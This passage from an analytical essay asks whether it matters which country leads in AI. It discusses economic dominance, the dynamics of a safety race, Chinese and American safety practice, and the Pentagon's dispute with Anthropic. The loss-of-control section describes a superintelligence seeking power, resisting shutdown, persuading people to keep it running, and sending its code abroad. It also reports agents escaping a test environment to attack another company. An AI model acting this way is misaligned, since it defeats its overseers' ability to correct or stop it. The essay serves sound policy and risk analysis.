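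Germans would not necessarily own what is produced in Germany. Kokotajlo compared the robot factories to the railways and mines that European colonisers built in Africa and India, often through trade, without making the local people powerful. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but pointed out that the German government could tax whatever American companies made there. Colonial powers also usually controlled the local government or had troops nearby to protect their property. Without such control or troops, an American owner would depend on German law to keep its factories and profits.

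### Later break-aways

The fourth objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives four reasons why potential members might join the bloc anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group could use to justify a second break. They might use AI to make binding promises to stay together. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He finds the second and fourth reasons especially convincing.

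But the fourth doesn't apply to a group of allies, the kind of bloc he considers most likely to try. The United States produces about half the output of the group described above, so its partners would have an obvious reason to fear being cut off next. They might demand a guaranteed share of the best AI before agreeing to cut off anyone else, and such guarantees would spread the technology further.

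### Resources in space

Davidson's second argument is that a country could seize resources nobody owns yet, above all the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest might increase its output a billionfold, provided it didn't run out of raw materials first.

If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its economy, shares of world output would stay the same. But this could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States had reached 90 per cent of world output because it had better technology. If economies were confined to Earth, its growth would eventually slow as technology reached its limits, and other countries would catch up. But if it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, other countries would have far less energy to use even after matching its technology.

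A country could also become dominant through space, if having 60 per cent of the world economy let it take more than 90 per cent of the resources there. Davidson calls this plausible but doesn't try to settle it. It would probably require equipment that could use captured energy to build more of itself. If such equipment doubled every month, a country that arrived seven months before the next would have 128 times as much of it. The race would be less one-sided if doubling took years, or if launching the first equipment from Earth remained the main limit.

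The leader would also have to keep others away from what it had claimed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds both the United States and China, forbids countries to claim territory in space but is less clear about who owns extracted materials. A treaty might not restrain a country with an overwhelming lead, but rivals would see the launches and know what they stood to lose. Davidson suggests the leader could promise to respect its rivals' sovereignty, but they would have to trust that promise for as long as the leader controlled the resources.

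### Whether a small country could do it

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson is too cautious. In their debate he called it "pretty obvious" that the United States could outgrow the world with a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion, and argued that China or perhaps even Israel could do it too. In his example, Israel gets superintelligence six months before the United States. It sells software, drugs, films and advice to the world and spends the income on minerals and factories. By the time its rivals have similar AI, it has more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity and can stop trading with them. He assumed that nobody would attack or blockade Israel.

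The idea goes back to *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which argued from historical cases that a lead can be decisive even if AI progress has no sudden jump. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* conjectured that the lead a country needs shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. He thinks a 30-year lead has been enough since the Industrial Revolution, so three years would be enough at 10 times the pace, and about four months at 100 times.

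Davidson doubted that factories and robots could multiply so quickly. He estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, though he later thought it could double faster by the end of an intelligence explosion. Israel has about 0.5 per cent of world output. Even if no other economy grew, Israel's output would have to double nearly eight times to reach half of the world total. To get there in six months, it would have to double every 24 days. The United States, starting from 25 per cent, would have to double its output about every four months to reach half in the same time. At one doubling a year, Israel would take almost eight years and the United States about 19 months.

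In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect industry to grow slowly at first, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. If AI progress levelled off while factories were still multiplying slowly, the countries following the leader would get nearly equal AI in time to use their much larger industries. Kokotajlo expects the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap, with the leader's factories already far ahead by then. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop tiny self-replicating machines in less than three months at between 5 and 50 per cent.

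They also disagreed about how much bargaining power existing companies would have. Davidson thought ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the follower. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligence could hack such companies, buy them, bribe their staff or pay their suppliers to build rival machines. Davidson expected that last option to take many months, since ASML had built up its factories from years of the suppliers' output.

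A small country would also first have to get ahead. Kokotajlo conceded that the United States would catch up quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's compute. A Microsoft comparison of countries' best models from November 2025 put Israel 11 months behind the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers.

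### Whether growth would accelerate enough

The argument depends on growth far faster than any on record. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argued that such growth is possible, partly on the evidence of the past 10,000 years. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3 per cent. He explained this by a loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI workers could restore the loop. He concluded that growth above 30 per cent a year was plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

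Most economists do not expect the leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work. In that scenario, their median growth forecast for 2050 was still only 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7 per cent.

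Growth at those rates would change national shares of world output slowly. If the United States grew at 3.5 per cent a year for 25 years and everyone else at 2.5 per cent, its share would rise from 25 to 30 per cent. If the United States grew at 7 per cent instead, its share would still be just under half.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed reason to doubt that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. It models production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the slowest ones limit total output. For example, suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and its total output is their harmonic mean, an average that low values dominate. If AI makes output in nine of the tasks unlimited and the tenth stays the same, total output rises only tenfold. Moving people from the nine automated tasks to the tenth would raise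 total output further, but it would still be finite.

In their simulations, growth speeds up for at least 50 years because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. But if AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Their figures are preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in the past, a step they call "heroic".

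Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in their fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects research and development, cites a newer model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

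The two sides are closer than their forecasts suggest. Davidson assumes that machines can do all mental and physical work, and growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do the last essential tasks. They disagree mainly about when that will happen. Many of the low forecasts don't address full automation. The Council of Economic Advisers lists estimates that AI will raise output by between 1 and 45 per cent in total, nearly all of which assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. It puts AGI outside the scope of its analysis, but cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that AI able to do every human task would bring growth of 45 per cent a year. At that rate an economy would double in less than two years, which is about the speed required for Davidson's argument.

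The pace of AI research in 2026 gave economists reason to expect AI to do most mental work sooner than they had thought. It gave them much less reason to change their forecasts for physical work, where robots are still far behind. Until machines can do physical work too, bottlenecks would also affect how the gains are divided. If skilled manual workers, mines and specialised factories were the scarce inputs, the countries that had them could charge the leader a high price for their use.

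### Whether the leader would block diffusion

Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether it would.

American policy has mostly been to export AI technology rather than keep it at home. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers described the government's aim as "global dominance through technology exports". The European Union had agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and Qatar had joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. These exports bring in money and influence now, but they also help other countries build the industries that would keep the United States from outgrowing them. A government that wanted to outgrow its allies would have to cancel such deals, and Chinese companies would gladly sell to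 those countries instead.

A block aimed only at China is more likely, since the United States already restricts chip exports there. Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend these controls. But chip smuggling and Trump's loosening of the controls in December 2025 make such a plan look harder to carry out. A full block would have to cover robots, machine tools and AI services as well as chips, and it would have to last until the allies' advantage had compounded. Meanwhile, China would have its own AI, only months behind, and more industrial robots than any other country for that AI to operate.

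Davidson also considers a small group that seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Such a group could ban profitable exports without worrying about companies or voters. If an ordinary American or Chinese government stays in power, it is therefore fairly unlikely that one country will outgrow all the others. A bloc would have a better chance of outgrowing its rivals, but its members would have to share the technology with one another.

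How countries outside the leading bloc fare depends largely on what they can offer it. Germany has factories and skilled workers that an AI company would pay to use. A poor country with few factories and unreliable electricity has less to bargain with. Low-income countries, which accounted for less than 1 per cent of the world's AI use in 2024, could fall far behind even if nobody tried to exclude them.

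## Whether the leader's nationality matters if humans may lose control of AI

A country can use AI to dominate or outgrow others only if its people control the AI. The best argument that borders will not matter says that nobody will:

1. Some company will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would take control from everyone, including its makers.
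3. What it did afterwards would not depend on where they had built it.

If all three premises are true, the United States and China both lose, and it makes no difference what either would have done with the power.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons for the second premise. An AI with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it with more resources, and unlikely to achieve it if it were switched off. It would therefore have reason to gain power and resist shutdown, even if it were not conscious and had no ill will towards anyone. It could persuade people to leave it running, or send its code to a weak government and promise to help that government dominate the world. Rivalry between countries would make such an offer harder to refuse.

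The first premise is less certain. Developers reward a model for its behavior in training, but they largely can't tell what causes that behavior. A model may behave well because it has the aims they intended, or because it detects that they are testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. They were far from superintelligent, but the incident shows that developers can already fail to contain the systems they test. Experts still disagree about whether people would notice a misaligned AI in time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

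On this argument, the leader's values are irrelevant because nobody would get to act on them. But the leader's conduct still matters if taking care could help. Suppose a careful leader has a 2 per cent chance of keeping control and a careless one has none. With the invented numbers used earlier for the other terms, the influence term falls to about 0.01, while the control term is 2. Someone who is almost sure of disaster can therefore have a strong reason to care who leads.

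Which country leads could affect how likely humans are to keep control of AI. A developer that is far ahead can spend time on safety without losing its lead. One government may be more willing than the other to stop a dangerous project. Companies and regulators in the two countries also differ in what they do to keep AI under control.

### How a lead can pay for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead during an intelligence explosion and use the time for extra work on alignment. Whether it could afford to do so depends on how its rivals would respond. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. The model has these variables:

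- n is the number of teams.
- Capability is each team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- Safety is a number between 0 and 1 that each team chooses. It is also the chance that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
- e is enmity. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

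The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

If every team knows all the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It can be more careful when Δ, its lead in capability over the second team, is larger. Its safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

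For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The follower would have to cut its safety level to 0.3 to catch up, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 60 per cent chance of seeing the leader succeed, which is worth 0.5 to it. Both options are worth 0.3, so the follower has no reason to take the risk. If enmity were 1, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.3 to deter the follower, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 70 per cent.

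Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but in this example only the follower's enmity affects the result. A country that its rivals fear less can therefore be more careful. If American officials say they want to use AI to dominate China, they give Chinese developers a reason to take risks, which leaves American developers less time for safety. The values that rivals expect a leader to impose can affect the chance that humans keep control, even though nobody could impose those values if control were lost.

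The result is different if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team would win one time in n without the cut, and in those cases the cut adds x to the chance of disaster. The gain equals the loss when safety is μ/(en), again capped at 1.

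The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1. At that value, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
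| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and having more teams usually does too. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close could lose its lead by being careful. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other this kind of information in 2026 by publishing records of their training progress. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

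The percentages mean little, because the model leaves out so much. In the model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't learn from one another's mistakes. A sufficiently careful team can also always eliminate the risk, which may not be true of superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

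#### Whether the American lead can buy safety

Companies are the ones competing, so a national lead does not necessarily give any one developer time to pause. The United States is about seven months ahead of China, but Anthropic does not have that much of a lead over OpenAI, and if it paused for three months, another American company could overtake it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The country can use its lead for caution only if the government restrains all the leading American companies at once, or if they agree to slow down together.

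Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use the lead this way. They say the Trump administration seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also argue that racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time to solve alignment, takes money and researchers away from safety, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

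The United States could avoid these harms by using some of its existing lead for safety work without speeding up. If it first sped up to gain a larger lead, dangerous AI would arrive sooner, and the country might lose more time for safety work than it gained. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they think China may feel forced to try if Americans keep talking about a race.

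The United States could also widen its lead by slowing China down, as it tries to do with restrictions on chip exports. This might make Chinese developers less careful. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports that several people at China's largest AI conference, held in Shanghai in July, told him that developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. These people have an interest in saying this because they want more chips, but it is plausible because safety tests need computing power too.

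### Whether the Chinese Communist Party would stop a dangerous AI

In May 2025 Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, gave a reason to think that China might be more ready than the United States to stop a dangerous project. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Chinese Communist Party is very afraid that someone, abroad or within its own ranks, will use AI to take its power, and that it therefore considers developing brakes as important as developing AI. Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier responsible for technology and cybersecurity. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are.

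Shih expected every government agency and company that used the AI to have people, placed there by the Party, who could stop it. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already had a person or team able to pull the plug, because every major Chinese internet company has one.

Some people who fear loss of control have used Shih's view to argue that a Chinese lead might be safer than an American one. Seeing a misaligned AI as a rival for power would be enough to make the Party stop it, even if the Party did not care about humanity. American officials are more reluctant to interfere with private companies and might act only after a public outcry. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the US government intervenes only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about a misaligned system.

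Supporters of this argument also point out that China has given up some speed in AI for other aims. It protected its own chipmakers by turning away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale. It has also publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, although such rulings make AI less profitable for companies.

These decisions are weak evidence of caution about losing control. China may expect homemade chips to help it go faster in the long run, and a government can protect jobs without considering alignment. Shih himself expects the Party to spend heavily on AI. His example of a reason to pull the plug was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could deal with it. Censors can see that kind of failure, but they might not notice a misaligned AI that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop.

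The Party's means of slowing or stopping AI projects would also work only if officials passed on bad news. An inspector who reported a serious problem could delay a project that powerful people wanted, and might suffer for it. Before the Chernobyl disaster, Soviet officials knew of a dangerous flaw in the reactor's design but did not properly warn its operators. In January 2020, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. A worried engineer in China would probably have to tell the Party in private, and would need to reach someone who understood the warning and wanted to hear it.

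China's record of enforcing its existing AI rules is another reason for doubt. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a report that describes enforcement as "selective and uneven", with regulators acting in campaigns that follow the Party's instructions. The paper also gives civil nuclear power as a counterexample, since by most accounts China regulates it well even though its nuclear regulators are not truly independent. But nuclear regulators know how reactors fail and have some outside oversight from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and AI regulators have neither advantage.

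An American engineer has a better chance of warning the public, though not a certain one. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even a public warning doesn't guarantee that the government will act, as President Trump's response to calls for a slowdown showed.

China's willingness to slow AI development may depend on whether it is ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the Chinese Communist Party uses technology to promote growth when it feels behind and reasserts control when it feels strong. If this pattern holds, China would be more cautious in the lead than it is now, and American efforts to keep it behind could make it less cautious. But the controls the Party tightens when it feels strong are largely ideological, and controls such as strict censorship would do little to align a superintelligence.

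Open-weight models are a more practical problem for Shih's view. DeepSeek cannot switch off copies of a model that people in other countries have already downloaded. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai was worried about hacking, but the same delay could give it time to look for signs of misalignment before publication, after which it could not stop people from using the model.

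### Safety practice in the two countries

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, had seven experts grade nine companies overall and in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers efforts to prevent catastrophes such as loss of control.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
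| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a difference of about one grade. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large. If these grades are a fair guide to the risk, it matters more which American company leads than whether the leader is American or Chinese. Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, so strict regulation does not guarantee careful companies.

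The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the countries. Companies earn marks for publishing safety plans and whistleblower policies, and the Future of Life Institute's graders had less evidence about companies that published little. None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework. According to the index, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. A company might do useful safety work without publishing it, or publish an impressive plan and ignore it. The graders also considered only evidence up to 3 June, before agents from the second-placed company attacked Hugging Face.

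The American companies' advantage is clearer in research and testing than in restraint. The index credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research, and OpenAI with strong outside testing. These tests could help a developer notice that it was losing control. But the experts called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". One of their objections to current methods was that detecting a problem does not prevent it. The four highest-ranked companies are also the ones that weakened their promises to pause.

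#### Government rules

No US government agency is clearly responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to release. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for testing models, but the process is voluntary and concentrates on cyberattacks, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Several agencies are competing to lead it. If a company found signs of misalignment and wanted to continue anyway, the order would not stop it.

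China has more binding rules, though officials designed most of them to control AI output. Loss of control has recently become more prominent. A national framework from September 2025 made preventing it a governing principle, and a researcher quoted by China Daily said the framework aimed to protect humanity's long-term survival, among other things. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In July 2026 Xi Jinping mentioned the loss of control of AI in a speech at the Shanghai conference, his first known reference to the danger as one specific to AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that China's AI regulator also raised the risk in September.

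Experts disagree about what Xi meant. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it is not clear that China's leaders are worried about misalignment as AI safety researchers understand it. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks Beijing took the safety of general-purpose models less seriously when China's lagged behind and has paid more attention as they approached the frontier. Her account fits the pattern the Carnegie Endowment describes, but she is unsure whether China will act on its words.

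Two visitors to the same conference formed different impressions of Chinese safety work. Graylin found that developers mostly treated safety as obeying government rules and gave little priority to loss of control. Paul Triolo saw a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that could test advanced models. He was especially impressed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models itself and so has the engineering skill to examine other developers' models. But he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to them before release. Both visitors could be right, since China could have capable safety researchers whom its AI companies are free to ignore.

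To stop a misaligned AI in time, somebody has to notice the danger, tell people with the power to stop it, and persuade them to act. American companies seem better at noticing the danger, and American employees can warn the public more freely. The Chinese government could order a halt more easily, but its officials may not recognise the danger or hear about it. The American advantage in research and testing is better documented than the Chinese Communist Party's willingness to stop a misaligned system, so today an American lead probably gives people a somewhat better chance of keeping control. That could change if American companies kept weakening their commitments or if China gave its testers real authority.

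### Developers who are not in the lead

A careful leader can't keep AI under control by itself if a careless follower builds an equally dangerous system a few months later. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when one team wins, so the losers' precautions don't matter. In reality, other developers may continue. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few could compete with the leaders now, but more might if better algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary.

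Suppose that five developers reach a dangerous level of ability and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control. The chance that at least one loses control is 41 per cent. If the leader halves its own risk, that chance falls only to 38 per cent. If all five halve theirs, it falls to 23 per cent.

The leader's care could matter much more if it let people use the first superintelligence safely. They might then use the system to secure computer networks, solve alignment for everyone or prevent others from building dangerous systems. In a fast transition, a lead of a few months might be long enough for this. But stopping others would require their agreement or a great deal of power over them, and a rival that feared such power would have another reason to cut corners on safety before the leader gained it.

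## Whether governments would still be the ones deciding

A country that used superintelligence to secure the world's computer networks, or to stop other countries' dangerous projects, would be doing what people expect governments to do. But companies build the leading AI systems, and a fast transition could leave governments unable to keep up. Let s be the chance that a state wields the influence a lead brings. If s is close to zero, it may seem not to matter which state is ahead.

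People who say that states will stop deciding have different futures in mind. A company could become more powerful than its government, or a few people could use AI to take the government over. Political life could change as much as it did after the Industrial Revolution, so that countries no longer matter the way they do now. Or an aligned superintelligence could make everyone so well off that nobody's position matters.

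### A company that outgrows its government

In an appendix to the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get a temporary lead by automating its research first, then extend that lead by buying up most AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's useful mental labour, but not the world's factories, machines and mines. To outgrow everyone else, it would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

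Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company could not buy much of that, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. He supposes it starts with $1 trillion of them and has nine months. It would end with $512 trillion if they doubled every month, about $23 trillion if they doubled every two months, and $1.7 trillion if they doubled once a year. Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world. A company does have an advantage over a country because a single management can refuse every sale that would spread its technology.

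The company would also need governments to leave it alone while it built trillions of dollars' worth of factories on their territory. Davidson expects the company's own government to have strong security reasons to intervene, since the company could use its factories to make weapons.

The English East India Company is probably the closest historical case. In 1803 it ruled much of India and had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament put the company's rule under a government board in 1784, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and took over its territory and army after the rebellion of 1857. The directors lived in Britain and depended on Parliament to renew their charter, so they could not use their soldiers in India to resist. But Parliament took more than 70 years to take full control. Indians had no say under the company or Parliament, and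 the company's nationality mattered a great deal to them because its profits and senior officials were British.

### What governments can do to companies

AI companies depend on territory even more than the East India Company did. Their data centres need land, cooling and a lot of electricity, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A government can cut off the power, arrest the directors or send soldiers into the building. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that if a government sees a company becoming extremely powerful, it can take control of the company by force, or threaten to.

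American law may allow something close to that. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. A president could perhaps use it to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

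Earlier presidents had mixed success. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, under a law Congress had passed the year before, and the government ran them until March 1920. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War without such a law, the Supreme Court made him give them back less than two months later.

A fast transition makes it harder to replace existing authorities. Writing a constitution, building a party or setting up an international body takes years. A transition that took two years could begin and end under one president, with the same courts and the same generals. Whoever held office at the start would have the legal power to tax, regulate and command the army, even if they understood AI poorly.

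But officials can only use that power if they know when to use it. The first detailed public assessment of Anthropic's acceleration came about a year after the company's pace had doubled. In a faster transition, a company might have AI that could defend the company's networks, or hide copies of itself abroad, before anyone in government realised what it could do. A government that seized a company in time would also need people to run it. Today many of the researchers could resign, leaving officials with a model they could use but perhaps not improve. Once AI did most of the research, resignations would matter less, and seizing the company would be more tempting.

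Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, imagine the US government seizing control of AI development because it fears a catastrophe, and other governments then starting their own programmes to avoid falling behind. Such a seizure would raise s, but by intensifying the race it could lower c, the chance that humans keep control.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how much control the US government has over a leading AI company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not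 anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it.

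On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

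#### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic could reach into Claude through a back door after delivery, but it abandoned that claim. Anthropic can't see directly how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it has no technical means of enforcing its terms. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found that it couldn't try to cripple a company it had decided not to use.

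Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over its lawful military uses. This objection becomes stronger as armies rely more on AI. A commander can plan around a missile's known limits more easily than around a model that may refuse an order.

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this ruling is compatible with the one in California because the cases involve different laws. The California case concerns a law on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training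 it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. He also found that the Pentagon had dropped the company over the contract, not its public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the law against any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

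#### Who controlled the company

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gave way over the company's two restrictions. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion after the ban, and in August the government was still discussing work with it on its new model, Mythos. A leading AI company can therefore defy the US government and prosper, at least when its demands are modest. Anthropic was trying to limit a contract, not to govern, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

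The Pentagon could also turn to OpenAI. If Anthropic had held a monopoly on the best AI, as in Davidson's scenario, the government would have had no good substitute and a much stronger reason to carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a company were strong enough to challenge the state.

The dispute is better evidence about speed. Nearly nine months after Hegseth's ultimatum, the courts had still not settled it. If AI were progressing at 10 times today's pace, that period would contain about seven years of progress at today's pace. Judges can act sooner in an emergency, but they may then defer to the government. When the Washington court refused to suspend the ban in April, it gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to financial harm to one company, according to Civil Rights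 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

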